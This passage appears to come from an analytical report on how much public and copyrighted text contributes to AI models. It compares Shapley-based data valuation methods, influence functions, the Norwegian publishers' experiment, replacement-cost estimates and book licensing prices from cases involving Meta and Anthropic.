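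Copying, like splitting, can increase a player's share. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) covers games in which an addition is worth less the more there already is. In these games, a player who copies its data and enters twice never loses under the Shapley value, and can gain. If two archives are identical and either one alone provides the full value of 100, each gets 50. An owner who enters a copy as a third archive gets about 67 in total.

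This can happen with public inputs even if nobody cheats. An analyst may raise the public share by listing books, code, encyclopedias and government documents separately instead of as "text". An industry lobbyist can raise the private share by listing chips, engineers and capital separately. If those three and the text are all indispensable, the public share falls from half to a quarter.

Some other rules resist splitting but have other drawbacks. Burnat and Davidson discuss the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions over every group with equal weight, instead of over every order in which players could join. When one of two indispensable players splits in two, its two parts together still get half the value. But each of the three players now gets a quarter, so a quarter of the value is left unassigned.

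Another option is to break every input into tiny pieces. Shapley's 1967 paper shows, for a model of small landowners, that when each player is already small compared with the whole, splitting the players further hardly changes the values. Its formula for this case averages each input's marginal product as all the inputs grow together from nothing to full size. In the factory with Y = A√(LK), ideas get 50, workers 25 and machines 25, which add up to the output of 100. This removes the reward for dividing an input into more of the same kind, but the shares still depend on how many kinds of input there are. If data and science each multiply output separately, they get a third each, and the public's share is again two-thirds.

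The list of players therefore has to come from the decision the estimate is meant to inform. A government choosing between research grants and digitised archives needs data and science as separate players, because it can fund one without the other. A legislature considering one public claim against the companies has a better case for a single public player, with a share of 47.5 in the example. Anyone who prefers the 55 should be able to justify counting the public as two players. The 47.5 also needs a justification, because it counts a company that combines investors, engineers and chip suppliers as only one.

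## Crediting training data from inside the model

To apply the rules in the previous section, an analyst has to know what each group of inputs could produce. For training data, researchers try to measure this directly through data valuation, which estimates how much a piece or source of data adds to a model's performance. The natural test is to retrain the model without the data and see how much worse it does, but this usually costs far too much. The cheaper methods use gradients, the numbers that training software computes to decide how to adjust each of the model's weights.

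However, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) argued in *What is your data worth?* that a dataset's value depends on the learning algorithm, the test used to score the finished model and the rest of the training data.

### Training again without the data

The simplest method is leave-one-out:

φᵢ = V(D) − V(D∖{i})

Leave-one-out values a data source by how much a model's test score falls when the model is retrained without that source. Measuring n sources takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full training set and one without each source. Because this is a marginal contribution, two owners who supply nearly the same text both score close to zero. Ghorbani and Zou found the method poor at spotting bad data. They trained a different kind of model on each of three datasets with some wrong labels, then checked the examples in order of leave-one-out value, lowest first. For two of the three models, this found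 the wrong labels about as slowly as checking at random.

Data Shapley uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's test score among its data sources. The formula requires the test score of a separate model trained on each possible combination of sources. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n sources, including the empty set, which needs no training. Ten sources therefore require 1,023 trained models, and twenty require more than a million.

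Wang, Mittal and colleagues needed about four days on one Nvidia A100 chip to train GPT2-small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights (*Data Shapley in One Training Run*, 2024). At that rate, 1,023 runs would take 11 years on the same chip, although the runs on smaller combinations of data would finish sooner.

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of training runs by sampling. They add the sources one at a time in a random order, retrain after each addition and credit any change in score to the source just added. They repeat this with new orders and average the results. Within each order, they stop once further additions barely change the score and count the remaining sources as adding nothing. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, use 64 orders and store each result for reuse. With ten sources, 64 orders involve 640 additions, but many combinations recur,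 so they train only about 356 different models on average, roughly a third of the number needed to test every combination. The saving grows quickly with the number of sources. With 100 sources, 64 orders need at most 6,400 runs instead of about 10³⁰.

Sampling orderings adds error, which shrinks with the square root of the number sampled. If a source's contribution varies from order to order by about as much as its average, the typical error with 64 orderings is one-eighth of that average.

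Grouping the data by owner saves much more computation, because the amount needed depends on the number of players, not the number of documents. Ghorbani and Zou did this with medical records from the UK Biobank, treating 22 health centres as the players instead of thousands of patients. To value single examples, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use a compromise in *Fast-DataShapley*, treating each example in one group as a player and every other group as a single player. With 100 examples in ten groups, each calculation still has 19 players (10 examples and 9 groups) and 524,288 combinations. They tested the method only on images. Grouping also determines who the players are, and the previous section showed how much that choice can change the shares.

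For one kind of post-training data, the number of training runs can drop from 2ⁿ − 1 to n. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, studied preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. Under certain training methods, and if training reached a perfect optimum, each source would shift the log-probability of an answer by an amount that doesn't depend on the other sources. The shifts therefore add up:

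log p_S(y) = log p₀(y) + Σ [log pᵢ(y) − log p₀(y)] + constant

Here p₀ is the model before this training, pᵢ is the model after training on source i alone, and the sum runs over the sources in the combination S. The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when comparing answers. For nine sources, this takes nine training runs instead of 511. Real training isn't perfect, so the researchers compared the reconstructed scores with those of models they had actually trained on several sources. The gaps were no more than twice the difference between two runs of identical training with different random seeds. The method can score existing answers, but it does not produce a model that can write new ones.

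### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining. At the end of training, the pulls of the different examples on each weight roughly balance. Taking one example away upsets the balance a little, and calculus gives an estimate of how far the weights would move and what that would do to the error on a test passage:

increase in test error ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

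Here n is the number of training examples, and the two g's are the gradients for the test passage and the training example. H is the Hessian, which measures how the gradients change as the weights change. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the example helped the model with the test passage, and removing it would raise the error.

Influence functions can accurately estimate the effect of removing one training example but badly underestimate the effect of removing a whole source. Suppose a model is a single number, fitted to 300 training numbers by minimising half the squared error. A hundred of them are 2, a hundred are 4 and a hundred are 9, so the fitted number is their mean, 5. The test number is 8. Removing one of the 9s raises the test error by 0.0402, and the influence function predicts 0.0400. Removing all the 9s raises it by 8, but the hundred predictions add up to only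 4. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that removing data changes the model only slightly. This error matters more for a claim on behalf of the public, which concerns very large sources, than for a researcher tracing a single odd answer.

The Hessian is also too large to compute in full. For a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers approximate it. A team at Anthropic used an approximation called EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), on four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. They checked the results against a related quantity that measures a small adjustment to the finished model, not against new training runs. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares EK-FAC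 with other methods on a model of about 1.6 million weights. One of them, Arnoldi, gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation per comparison.

Another shortcut is to look only at the network's output layer, where much of the influence shows up. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) does this and cuts storage by up to 112 times compared with an earlier method. Its method works on OLMo, an openly released model with up to 32 billion weights, where two earlier gradient methods run out of memory.

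### Credit during a single run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid retraining in another way, by giving out credit while the model trains. They call this In-Run Data Shapley. At each step, the training software takes a small batch of examples and moves the weights by the sum of the examples' separate pushes. One step changes the model so little that the change in test error is close to the sum of each example's own effect. When effects simply add up, there is no need to average over combinations, because each example's Shapley value is just its own effect:

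credit of z ≈ Σₜ ηₜ × g(test, wₜ) · g(z, wₜ)

The sum runs over every step t whose batch included example z. The weights at that step are wₜ, and ηₜ sets how far they move. The product of the two gradients is large when they point the same way. The credits of all the examples add up to approximately the total fall in test error over the run.

On GPT2-small, this approximation was generally within 10 per cent of the true change at each step, and training ran at close to normal speed. A second version, which adds a term for the overlap between an example and the others in its batch, was within 4 per cent and ran at about half speed.

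Each training step starts from weights that earlier data had already shaped, though, so the method shows which examples improved the model during that particular run. Leave-one-out instead measures how good the model would have been if a source had been missing from the beginning. If a thousand pages explain the same fact, the ones that come up early should get most of the credit, because they leave little error for the later ones to remove.

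The credit given to web text depends on when in training it is measured. Wang, Mittal and colleagues measured how much different kinds of training data helped a model with a passage of mathematics. The credit for general web pages was positive in the first few steps, fell below zero and then settled at about zero, while scientific preprints received far more credit than their share of the text. The researchers suggest that the model learns grammar and common knowledge from general pages early on and then needs them less. An analyst who looked only at later training would conclude that most of the public's text contributed nothing.

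Wang, Mittal and colleagues also trained a model on passages and then tested it on rewritten versions. When the test passage shared only a topic with the original, their method still ranked the original around 142nd on average out of some 320,000 training passages. A method that compares words ranked it around 20,900th. They conclude that owners may deserve payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranking supports their claim that the text influenced the model, but it doesn't show that influence deserves payment.

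The formula assumes plain gradient descent, in which each example's gradient is applied directly to the weights. Developers nearly always use Adam, which rescales each weight's adjustment according to that weight's recent history. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that plain gradient descent is not a good enough stand-in for Adam, as Wang, Mittal and colleagues had thought it was. Shapley values computed by retraining under each method had a correlation of only 0.06, so data that were valuable under one were not reliably valuable under the other. The paper then derived a version of the formula for Adam that correlated above 0.99 with directly measured contributions and kept about 95 per cent of normal training speed. It gives the older formula's correlation as 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another, so it is unclear how inaccurate that formula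 is, but both figures are lower than the new version's.

| Method | Cost for n sources | Largest models in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 training runs | Small research models, when the sources are single documents |
| Data Shapley by retraining | 2ⁿ − 1 runs, or at most 64n with 64 orderings | Pythia (410 million weights) and the image generator Stable Diffusion, both in fine-tuning only |
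| Shapley from single-source models | n runs | Small open models such as Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, preference data only |
| Influence functions | No retraining; gradients for the examples and an approximate Hessian | 52 billion weights, at Anthropic |
| Output-layer method | No retraining | 32 billion weights, on an open model |
| In-Run Data Shapley | One run, at normal or half speed | GPT2-small (124 million weights) |

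### From credit to royalties

Two groups have turned these scores into payments. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, treat copyright owners as the players. When a user pays for an output x, such as a picture, the value of a group of owners S is how much more likely a model trained on their work would be to produce it:

v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

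The baseline probability p_∅ comes from a model trained only on public-domain data. If adding the owners' work makes the output eight times as likely as under this baseline, their contribution is 3 bits (log₂ 8). Each owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' Shapley values, with negative values set to zero.

The researchers tested this on small groups of owners. For paintings, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. For logos, they used four brands. For text, they first trained Pythia on general web pages, then fine-tuned it on combinations of five collections: medical abstracts, medical papers, Wikipedia, computer code and European Parliament proceedings.

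The shares mostly went where one would expect. The artist whose style a picture resembled got the largest share. For a medical abstract, the abstracts collection scored highest and medical papers also did well. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and the parliamentary proceedings, many of them not in English, had a negative value.

When the output was unrelated to any of the owners, such as a logo for Coca-Cola, the shares were almost equal. Wang, Deng and colleagues consider this sensible because no owner gets an outsized payment. But the shares always add up to 100 per cent, however little the owners contributed in total, so Google and Starbucks would split the full royalty on a Coca-Cola logo even if their logos had made almost no difference to it.

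The baseline matters more for the question of public value. The scheme gives the public domain no credit by construction, because it counts only what copyrighted work adds to a model already trained on public-domain data. An analyst could credit the public domain by starting from a model with no training data and treating the public domain as another contributor, but this would require a score for a model that has learned nothing.

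Wang, Deng and colleagues let the company choose what fraction of revenue the owners share, but they also suggest calculating it by adding the developer as a player without whom nothing has any value. The developer then received a far larger share than any single owner, largely because of that assumption. If the owners' contributions add up, an indispensable developer gets exactly half of the total regardless of what it did, and if the owners' works overlap, it gets more.

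*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a royalty scheme for AI-generated music. It resembles YouTube's system for finding songs in users' videos and sending the advertising money to the songs' owners. A generated piece doesn't contain a song that software can match, so the scheme uses influence functions to estimate how much each training piece raised the probability of the generated one. It then multiplies this estimate by the number of times people play the generated piece. Since the log-probability of a tune is the sum of the log-probabilities of its notes, the estimates add up across notes, and the platform can value clips of any length.

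To check the scores, the researchers retrained two music models without random subsets of the training pieces. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.30 and 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and random scores got about 0.01. The researchers call this reasonably high. It is high enough to show that the method detects a real effect, but musicians would have reason to object if their income depended on the scores.

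Similarity between pieces, which courts often use as evidence of copying, was much worse at predicting the effects of retraining. Three computer measures of similarity had correlations of 0.01 to 0.07 with those effects. They agreed with the influence scores on the few most influential pieces. But some other pieces had high influence scores even though they sounded nothing like the output, and removing them made the output noticeably less likely.

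The division of money also depends on the rule that converts scores into payments. One simulation, with 28,000 training pieces and 500 generated ones, applied three rules to the same attribution scores. Paying only the most influential piece for each output gave 60 per cent of the money to the top 1 per cent of pieces. Splitting each payment equally among the 500 most influential pieces gave the top 1 per cent 2.6 per cent of the money, and weighting those 500 by rank gave it 10.8 per cent.

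### How the estimates fail

The choice of test affects the value assigned to a data source more than any other decision. The European Parliament collection hurt Pythia on medical text but was by far the most valuable source for a passage of Swedish parliamentary debate. In the health-centre study, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that this was because its sick and healthy patients were of similar ages, while age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues scored the same nine sources with three automated judges, and the values differed, though most sources that did well with one judge did well with the others. For a frontier model, the test would have to represent everything people use the model for, weighted by what each use is worth. Only the companies have the usage records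 to build such a test, and a company could lower the estimated value of public text by including more of the tasks its private data cover.

Web text contains many duplicates, which divide credit among their owners. Tamine and colleagues show that when the number of data owners, I, is large, a given owner's Shapley value shrinks roughly in proportion to log(I)/I. Going from a thousand owners to a million cuts it by a factor of about 520. The value falls even faster for an owner whose data look just like everyone else's. Their model assumes that a dataset's usefulness depends only on its mix of content, so it leaves out any benefit from having more data with the same mix. Even so, the result explains why paying individual web authors by Shapley value would produce tiny sums, and why it makes more sense to value public text as a whole.

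Repeating a calculation can also change the result. In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) consider owners who supply a fresh random sample of their data each time, such as a hospital that provides 500 records from a much larger file. In their small worked example, the second of three owners gets 2.0 from one set of samples and 3.5 from another, and moves from last place to first. Xu, Luo and colleagues tested their pricing system with 12 training examples per subject. The Shapley scores had a rank correlation of −0.04 with the gain each source produced. The influence scores had a correlation of −0.93, which means they ranked the sources almost exactly backwards. The test was tiny, and the gain was itself a leave-one-out score from a simple stand-in model, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models, but they do show that a valuation system can produce precise-looking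 numbers that are wrong.

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that verifying attribution scores properly requires leave-one-out retraining, which takes too much compute for large models, so researchers often test whether the scores help with a practical task instead. For example, Wang, Mittal and colleagues deleted the 16 per cent of training passages with negative credit, and their model reached the same test error in about 25 per cent fewer steps. Such tests are useful to a developer who wants cleaner data, but they are not enough for a payment scheme, because a method can reliably identify the worst passages and still give the good ones shares that are wrong by a factor of three.

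Data owners would also adapt to any scheme that paid them. As the previous section described, an owner can gain under the Shapley value by entering copies of its data. Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their royalty shares have this flaw, and that an owner could pad a collection with other people's pictures or AI-generated ones. When Xu, Luo and colleagues duplicated noisy text, pricing by volume moved the noisy source up the ranking, while their combined score kept the original leader in first place. In-Run Data Shapley credits text whose gradient matches that of the test passages, so a seller who knew those passages could do better than duplication by writing text to match them.

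These scores measure how much data improves a model's predictions, which is different from what customers pay for. Suppose source A improves a model's log-probability by 3, source B improves it by 1, and together they improve it by 4. Their Shapley shares are 75 and 25 per cent. If customers will pay only for a model with an improvement of 4, neither source earns anything alone, and each should get half the revenue. If customers will pay for any model with an improvement of at least 3, A should get all of it. Wang, Deng and colleagues use log-probability in place of revenue because nobody knows what each combination of owners would have earned. Xu, Luo and colleagues turn scores into prices by multiplying a base price per token by a quality bonus, but somebody still has to choose both.

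The last problem has grown as post-training has become more important. The Anthropic team said that their results showed which texts made the model able to give a response, not why the finished assistant gave one answer instead of another. In reinforcement learning, a model learns largely from its own attempts, so there is no outside document containing the skill for an influence score to identify. Yet the model could not have made useful attempts without pretraining, so the two stages produce the result jointly, and dividing the credit requires one of the rules from the previous section. The 2025 work on multi-stage influence functions tries to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to pretraining text, and Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues can value preference data, but neither method covers long reinforcement learning. Credit for synthetic data would also have to pass back to whatever the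 models that generated it learned from.

### Who could run these methods

As of December 2026, nobody outside the laboratories has published a valuation of this kind for a current frontier model. Anthropic's 2023 study used the company's own models, which were smaller than the one behind its assistant at the time. Patterns of influence varied a good deal with model size, so the team was unsure how far its conclusions applied to the full-sized model. Outsiders can study OLMo because its developers released both the weights and the training data.

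An outsider has neither the finished weights nor the training data of a closed model. Influence functions need both, and retraining needs the data, the training software and enough chips to repeat the run. In-Run Data Shapley also needs its test passages ready before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out too. Deng, Jiang and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot enforce fair royalties by examining a model's outputs and would have to require access to the training process. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving copies of the weights during training so that someone could estimate the credit afterwards. The company would have to save them at that point because the finished weights do not contain the earlier ones.

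## Valuing bodies of text by removal, replacement cost and price

People without access to a closed model's internals can still estimate the value of a whole body of text, such as Wikipedia or a country's newspapers. They can compare smaller open models trained with and without it, work out what writers would charge to produce it again, or look at what AI companies have paid for similar material. For a single book, these methods give values ranging from nothing to tens of thousands of dollars.

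### Training with and without a source

This applies the leave-one-out test from the previous section to a few large sources instead of many documents, which makes it practical for small models.

*PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto, a language with about 60 million speakers, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. It used samples of this text to continue training XLM-R-base, a multilingual model with about 270 million weights, leaving out one group of sources in each run. Wikipedia made up only 0.7 per cent of the documents, but leaving it out cut the model's F1 score at recognising names from about 20 per cent to 10.3 per cent. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

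This is weak evidence that Wikipedia matters so much. Rahman trained each version only once, and the name test had 100 sentences for practice and 100 for scoring. With no added Pashto text, the model averaged 19.0 per cent, so adding everything except Wikipedia appeared to make it worse than adding nothing. In two other batches of runs, the same unmodified model averaged 13.0 and 43.4 per cent, a much wider gap than the one credited to Wikipedia. The test sentences also come from Wikipedia, which favours that source.

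Rahman's other measure, perplexity, is steadier. It is e raised to the average prediction error, so a perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely options. Perplexity was 6.06 with the full corpus, 6.41 without Wikipedia and 6.58 without the general web pages, which were half of all documents. Some of each increase is due to shorter training, because the runs with a missing source had 400 training steps and the full run had 750. Wikipedia's effect was still large for its size.

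A much bigger experiment began after organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government, in late 2023, for compensation for the use of their work in AI. The culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what that work contributed. The resulting report, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), covers 17 models with 7 billion weights each. The base model learned from 40 billion words, including web pages and public-domain books but no books or newspapers that publishers control. An extended model had the same amount of training on 82 billion words that included those books and newspapers. The researchers also trained the finished base model further on one category of text at a time. They scored the models on 28 tasks, most of them in Norwegian.

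| Text added | Words added | Average gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| All publisher-controlled text (extended model) | 26 billion, plus more foreign-language text | 6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20 billion | 6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9 billion | 6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12 billion | 3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5 billion | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly all of the gain with about a third of the publishers' words. Newspapers add 6.37 per cent on their own and nonfiction books add 3.22 per cent, but together they add only 6.52 per cent, because a model learns many of the same things from both. Nonfiction books therefore add just 0.15 per cent when the newspapers are already included. A Shapley division of the 6.52, which averages over the two possible orders of adding the sources, gives newspapers about 4.8 and nonfiction about 1.7.

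The figures for single categories probably overstate the text's value a little, since those models had about a sixth more training than the base model. Even so, fiction lowered the average score, so payments based on these scores would be negative for novelists. Fiction also made the model's writing more varied, which raises scores on few of the 28 tasks.

The gap between base and extended models nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on a great deal of text may gain little from more, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may have contained similar material. The gap also shrank when they trained the models on about 5,000 written instructions, a small version of the post-training that every commercial model gets. Both findings suggest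 that a single country's newspapers would add less to a frontier model than to a small Norwegian one.

After seeing the study's results, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had let researchers use their newspapers. The team had to remove about a billion of the base corpus's 40 billion words before releasing anything. Models trained on the remaining text performed as well as the originals.

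An appendix to *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that had further training with and without Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books taken offline after infringement complaints. On scientific papers, perplexity was 2.86 with the books and 3.03 without them under one training method, and 3.13 and 3.46 under another. The researchers suggest that professional writing is better structured and less noisy than other text. But they re-ran one of the methods themselves for the version without books, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. Llama 2's original training had also included Books3, according to the court ruling discussed below. The comparison therefore measures the gain from more training on the books, which may be much smaller than the gain from the original training on them.

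Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested a far larger removal by leaving out all text without an open licence. They gathered about 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including US government documents, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, open-access research, free software, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They then trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets.

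The open text did better than FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, but significantly worse on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues point to research that links one of the common-sense tests, HellaSwag, to personal blogs, tutorials, and pages on hobbies and sports. Their collection mostly lacks such pages, which were largely written by ordinary people who had never thought about licences.

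The team then trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. On more than half of the benchmarks, it beat models of the same size and training budget that were trained on unlicensed text, including Meta's first Llama. It led by a wide margin in writing code but again lagged on common sense. A second model, trained on two trillion tokens, was still competitive with Llama 2, although the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

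This experiment is especially useful for estimating the public's share because it approximates one of the combinations in the Shapley formula, a developer with only openly licensed text. That text was enough to match commercial models from 2023 that had the same training budget, but not the best small models of 2025. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests, though its training budget was also 18 to 36 times larger. Frontier laboratories train on more than 10 trillion tokens, far more than the Common Pile can supply without heavy repetition, so the experiment does not show how much a frontier model would lose if limited to openly licensed text.

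### Why one book appears to be worth nothing

Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. One of Meta's expert witnesses testified that a single book changed a model's performance by "less than 0.06% on industry standard benchmarks" and called the change indistinguishable from noise. This testimony is Meta's evidence, not a finding by the court. The quotation comes from a Vanity Fair article, by way of a blog post by nickmvincent.

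Meta's staff valued books as a group much more highly. The ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes one employee as saying the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". Books are long and consistent in style and structure, which helps a model handle long passages. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

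Both views can be correct. If a collection of 200,000 books improved a model by 5 per cent and every book contributed equally, one book would add 0.000025 per cent, which is 2,400 times smaller than the 0.06 per cent that the witness called noise. A test that imprecise would give the same result for a book from a valuable collection as for a book of gibberish.

Better measurement would not fully solve the problem, because the value of text depends on how much other text there is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model's score rises by 10 points each time its training text grows tenfold:

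score = 60 + 10 × log₁₀(share of the text kept)

A model trained on all the text scores 60. Removing one per cent of the text lowers the score by 0.04 points, and removing half lowers it by 3. If an analyst divides the text into a hundred equal parts and removes each in turn, putting it back before removing the next, the hundred losses add up to only 4.4 points. The other 55.6 points depend on the text as a whole, so they are not counted in any individual loss. A company may therefore be right that no single author's work matters, even if most of its product's performance depends on authors as a group.

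Some small sources can matter individually because they have few substitutes. In the Pashto corpus, 16,867 digitised books and reports made up 0.6 per cent of the documents, but 35 per cent of the distinct word forms appeared only in them. Some of those forms are probably scanning errors, but one archive could still make a visible difference for a language with little written material online.

### What it would cost to write the text again

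Replacement cost is the price of producing an equally useful substitute from scratch. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated it for the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which is a slow typing speed with no time to think. They set the wage at $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. The formula is simple:

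cost = (number of words ÷ 1,800 words an hour) × $3.85

Writing a trillion words would take 556 million hours and cost about $2.1 billion. A novel of 70,000 words would cost $150. For each of the 64 models, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training, counting hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. Kandpal and Raffel summarise the range as 10 to 1,000 times, though they put the ratio at 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The text would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they looked at, and more than all of it at three.

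The ratio to training cost is a poor guide to how much the text matters, because it rises whenever engineers find a cheaper way to train, even if the text stays the same. DeepSeek-V3's very high ratio partly reflects an unusually cheap training run.

The dollar figures are also deliberately low estimates of the cost of labour. Kandpal and Raffel's method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much. The method prices an academic paper at $11, which covers typing the paper but not the research it reports.

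The harder question is whether the cost of writing text again says anything about its value to an AI company. Consider GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 7 trillion words. Those words would cost at least $15 billion at the typing rate, and about $5.6 trillion at *Britannica*'s cost per word. The second figure is more than four times the valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in late 2026. If text could be had only at that price, nobody would build the model. A buyer will pay no more than the smaller of two amounts:

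maximum price = min(cost of the cheapest adequate substitute, value the text adds)

Replacement cost is therefore an upper limit on what a buyer would pay for the text, and sometimes that limit is far too high to be informative. At most, it measures what the company saved, and only if the company would otherwise have paid writers.

The cheapest substitute may also cost much less than typing the same number of words. Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost by usefulness but measure it by volume, because most companies disclose only the size of their training sets. They cite research showing that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. On that basis, a quarter of the words would be enough, and the cost would fall from $15 billion to under $4 billion. For court decisions, science and code, the Common Pile is already a free substitute for much copyrighted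 text. Hobby pages and personal blogs would be harder to replace, because a developer would have to pay people to write new ones.

The text also already exists and is nonrival. If ten laboratories train on the same 7 trillion words, applying the method to each gives the text a value of at least $15 billion per laboratory, or $150 billion in total, for work that people did once. Most of them did it for reasons unrelated to AI. A journalist's salary came from readers and advertisers, and someone who answered a question on a forum wanted to help the person asking. An analyst could assign part of the original cost to AI and the rest to earlier uses, but the cost records don't show how to split it.

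The replacement-cost calculation still shows how much human work went into the training data, even under very conservative assumptions, and Kandpal and Raffel use it to argue that the workers deserve payment. Their argument is about fairness and does not depend on what the text is worth to the buyer. When we calculate the value due to each input, replacement cost should serve only as an upper limit, and only for text that a developer would realistically commission.

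### What buyers pay

Using actual prices avoids guessing typing speeds. But the price of a licence depends on what the buyer can do without one, and buyers can often take text for free.

According to the District Court, Meta at first wanted to license books and approached several major publishers. It learned that the right to license a book for AI training usually belongs to the author, and that no organisation negotiated for authors collectively. Only one publisher quoted a price. In spring 2023 Meta decided to use LibGen, an online library of pirated books, and it abandoned the negotiations after confirming that LibGen contained most of what the publishers could offer.

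*Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) gives a harsher account, though only from one side of the case. It says Meta signed four small book deals in 2023 and avoided larger ones partly because paying for a single book would weaken its argument that it didn't have to pay. It also says that by June 2024 Meta planned to license 10 to 20 per cent of the text for Llama 4, starting with publishers whose books were missing from the pirate archives. If so, the price of a book depended mainly on whether a pirated copy already existed.

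The court gave Meta summary judgment on the training claim. The authors had argued that Meta's copying deprived them of licence fees. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, and the question was whether the law required one. He added that the ruling covered only these thirteen authors and their weak record. He thought companies would have to pay in many other cases, because AI-written books could flood the market for human ones.

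Larger sums have gone to owners with a continuing supply of new text. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. These payments also cover other uses, for example fast access to new posts or the right to show articles to users, so the companies paid less than these totals for training text. Reddit's users, who wrote the posts, got none of the fee.

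Wikipedia shows the opposite problem, because its licence lets anyone copy the articles without buying them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, does sell Wikimedia Enterprise, which gives heavy users a fast and reliable feed of the articles. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers, without saying what each one pays. These customers are paying for delivery. The price of the text itself is zero, although developers have relied on it for years, and the same is true of government documents and most of the Common Pile. Market prices will therefore undervalue the most public text more than any other kind.

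Books are the one kind of text with several prices to compare. In November 2024, HarperCollins authors reported offers of $2,500 a title, half of a $5,000 fee, to let an AI company train on their books for three years. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors led by Andrea Bartz, and Judge William Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that month. He had ruled in June that training on books was fair use, meaning that US copyright law allows it without permission, but had let the claim over Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies go forward.

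| Basis | Amount for one book | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on training in the Meta case | $0 | The evidence thirteen authors presented |
| Meta's $100 million budget, spread over the 2 million works it took from LibGen's fiction section | $50 | What Meta was willing to consider |
| Kandpal and Raffel's typing cost | $150 | A slow typing speed and a low wage |
| Anthropic settlement | about $3,000 | Penalties for piracy |
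| HarperCollins offer, for three years | $5,000 | A negotiation over books still under copyright |
| *Britannica*'s cost per word, for 70,000 words | $56,000 | What expert writers and editors cost |

The Anthropic figure is twenty times the typing cost. It is better understood as the price of avoiding a trial than as the market price of a book for AI, though people have quoted it as the latter. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a jury could have awarded far more than $1.5 billion. The payment is the same for a thriller and a chemistry textbook, whatever a model learned from either. It settles claims about past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for future use.

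Under Judge Alsup's ruling, the lawful way to train on a book without a licence was to buy a copy and scan it, which Anthropic had also done on a large scale. A book's contents would then cost the price of one second-hand copy plus the scanning. Two days later, Judge Chhabria criticised Alsup's reasoning and said that training without permission would often be illegal. Until higher courts settle the matter, licence prices will depend partly on how buyers and sellers expect them to rule.

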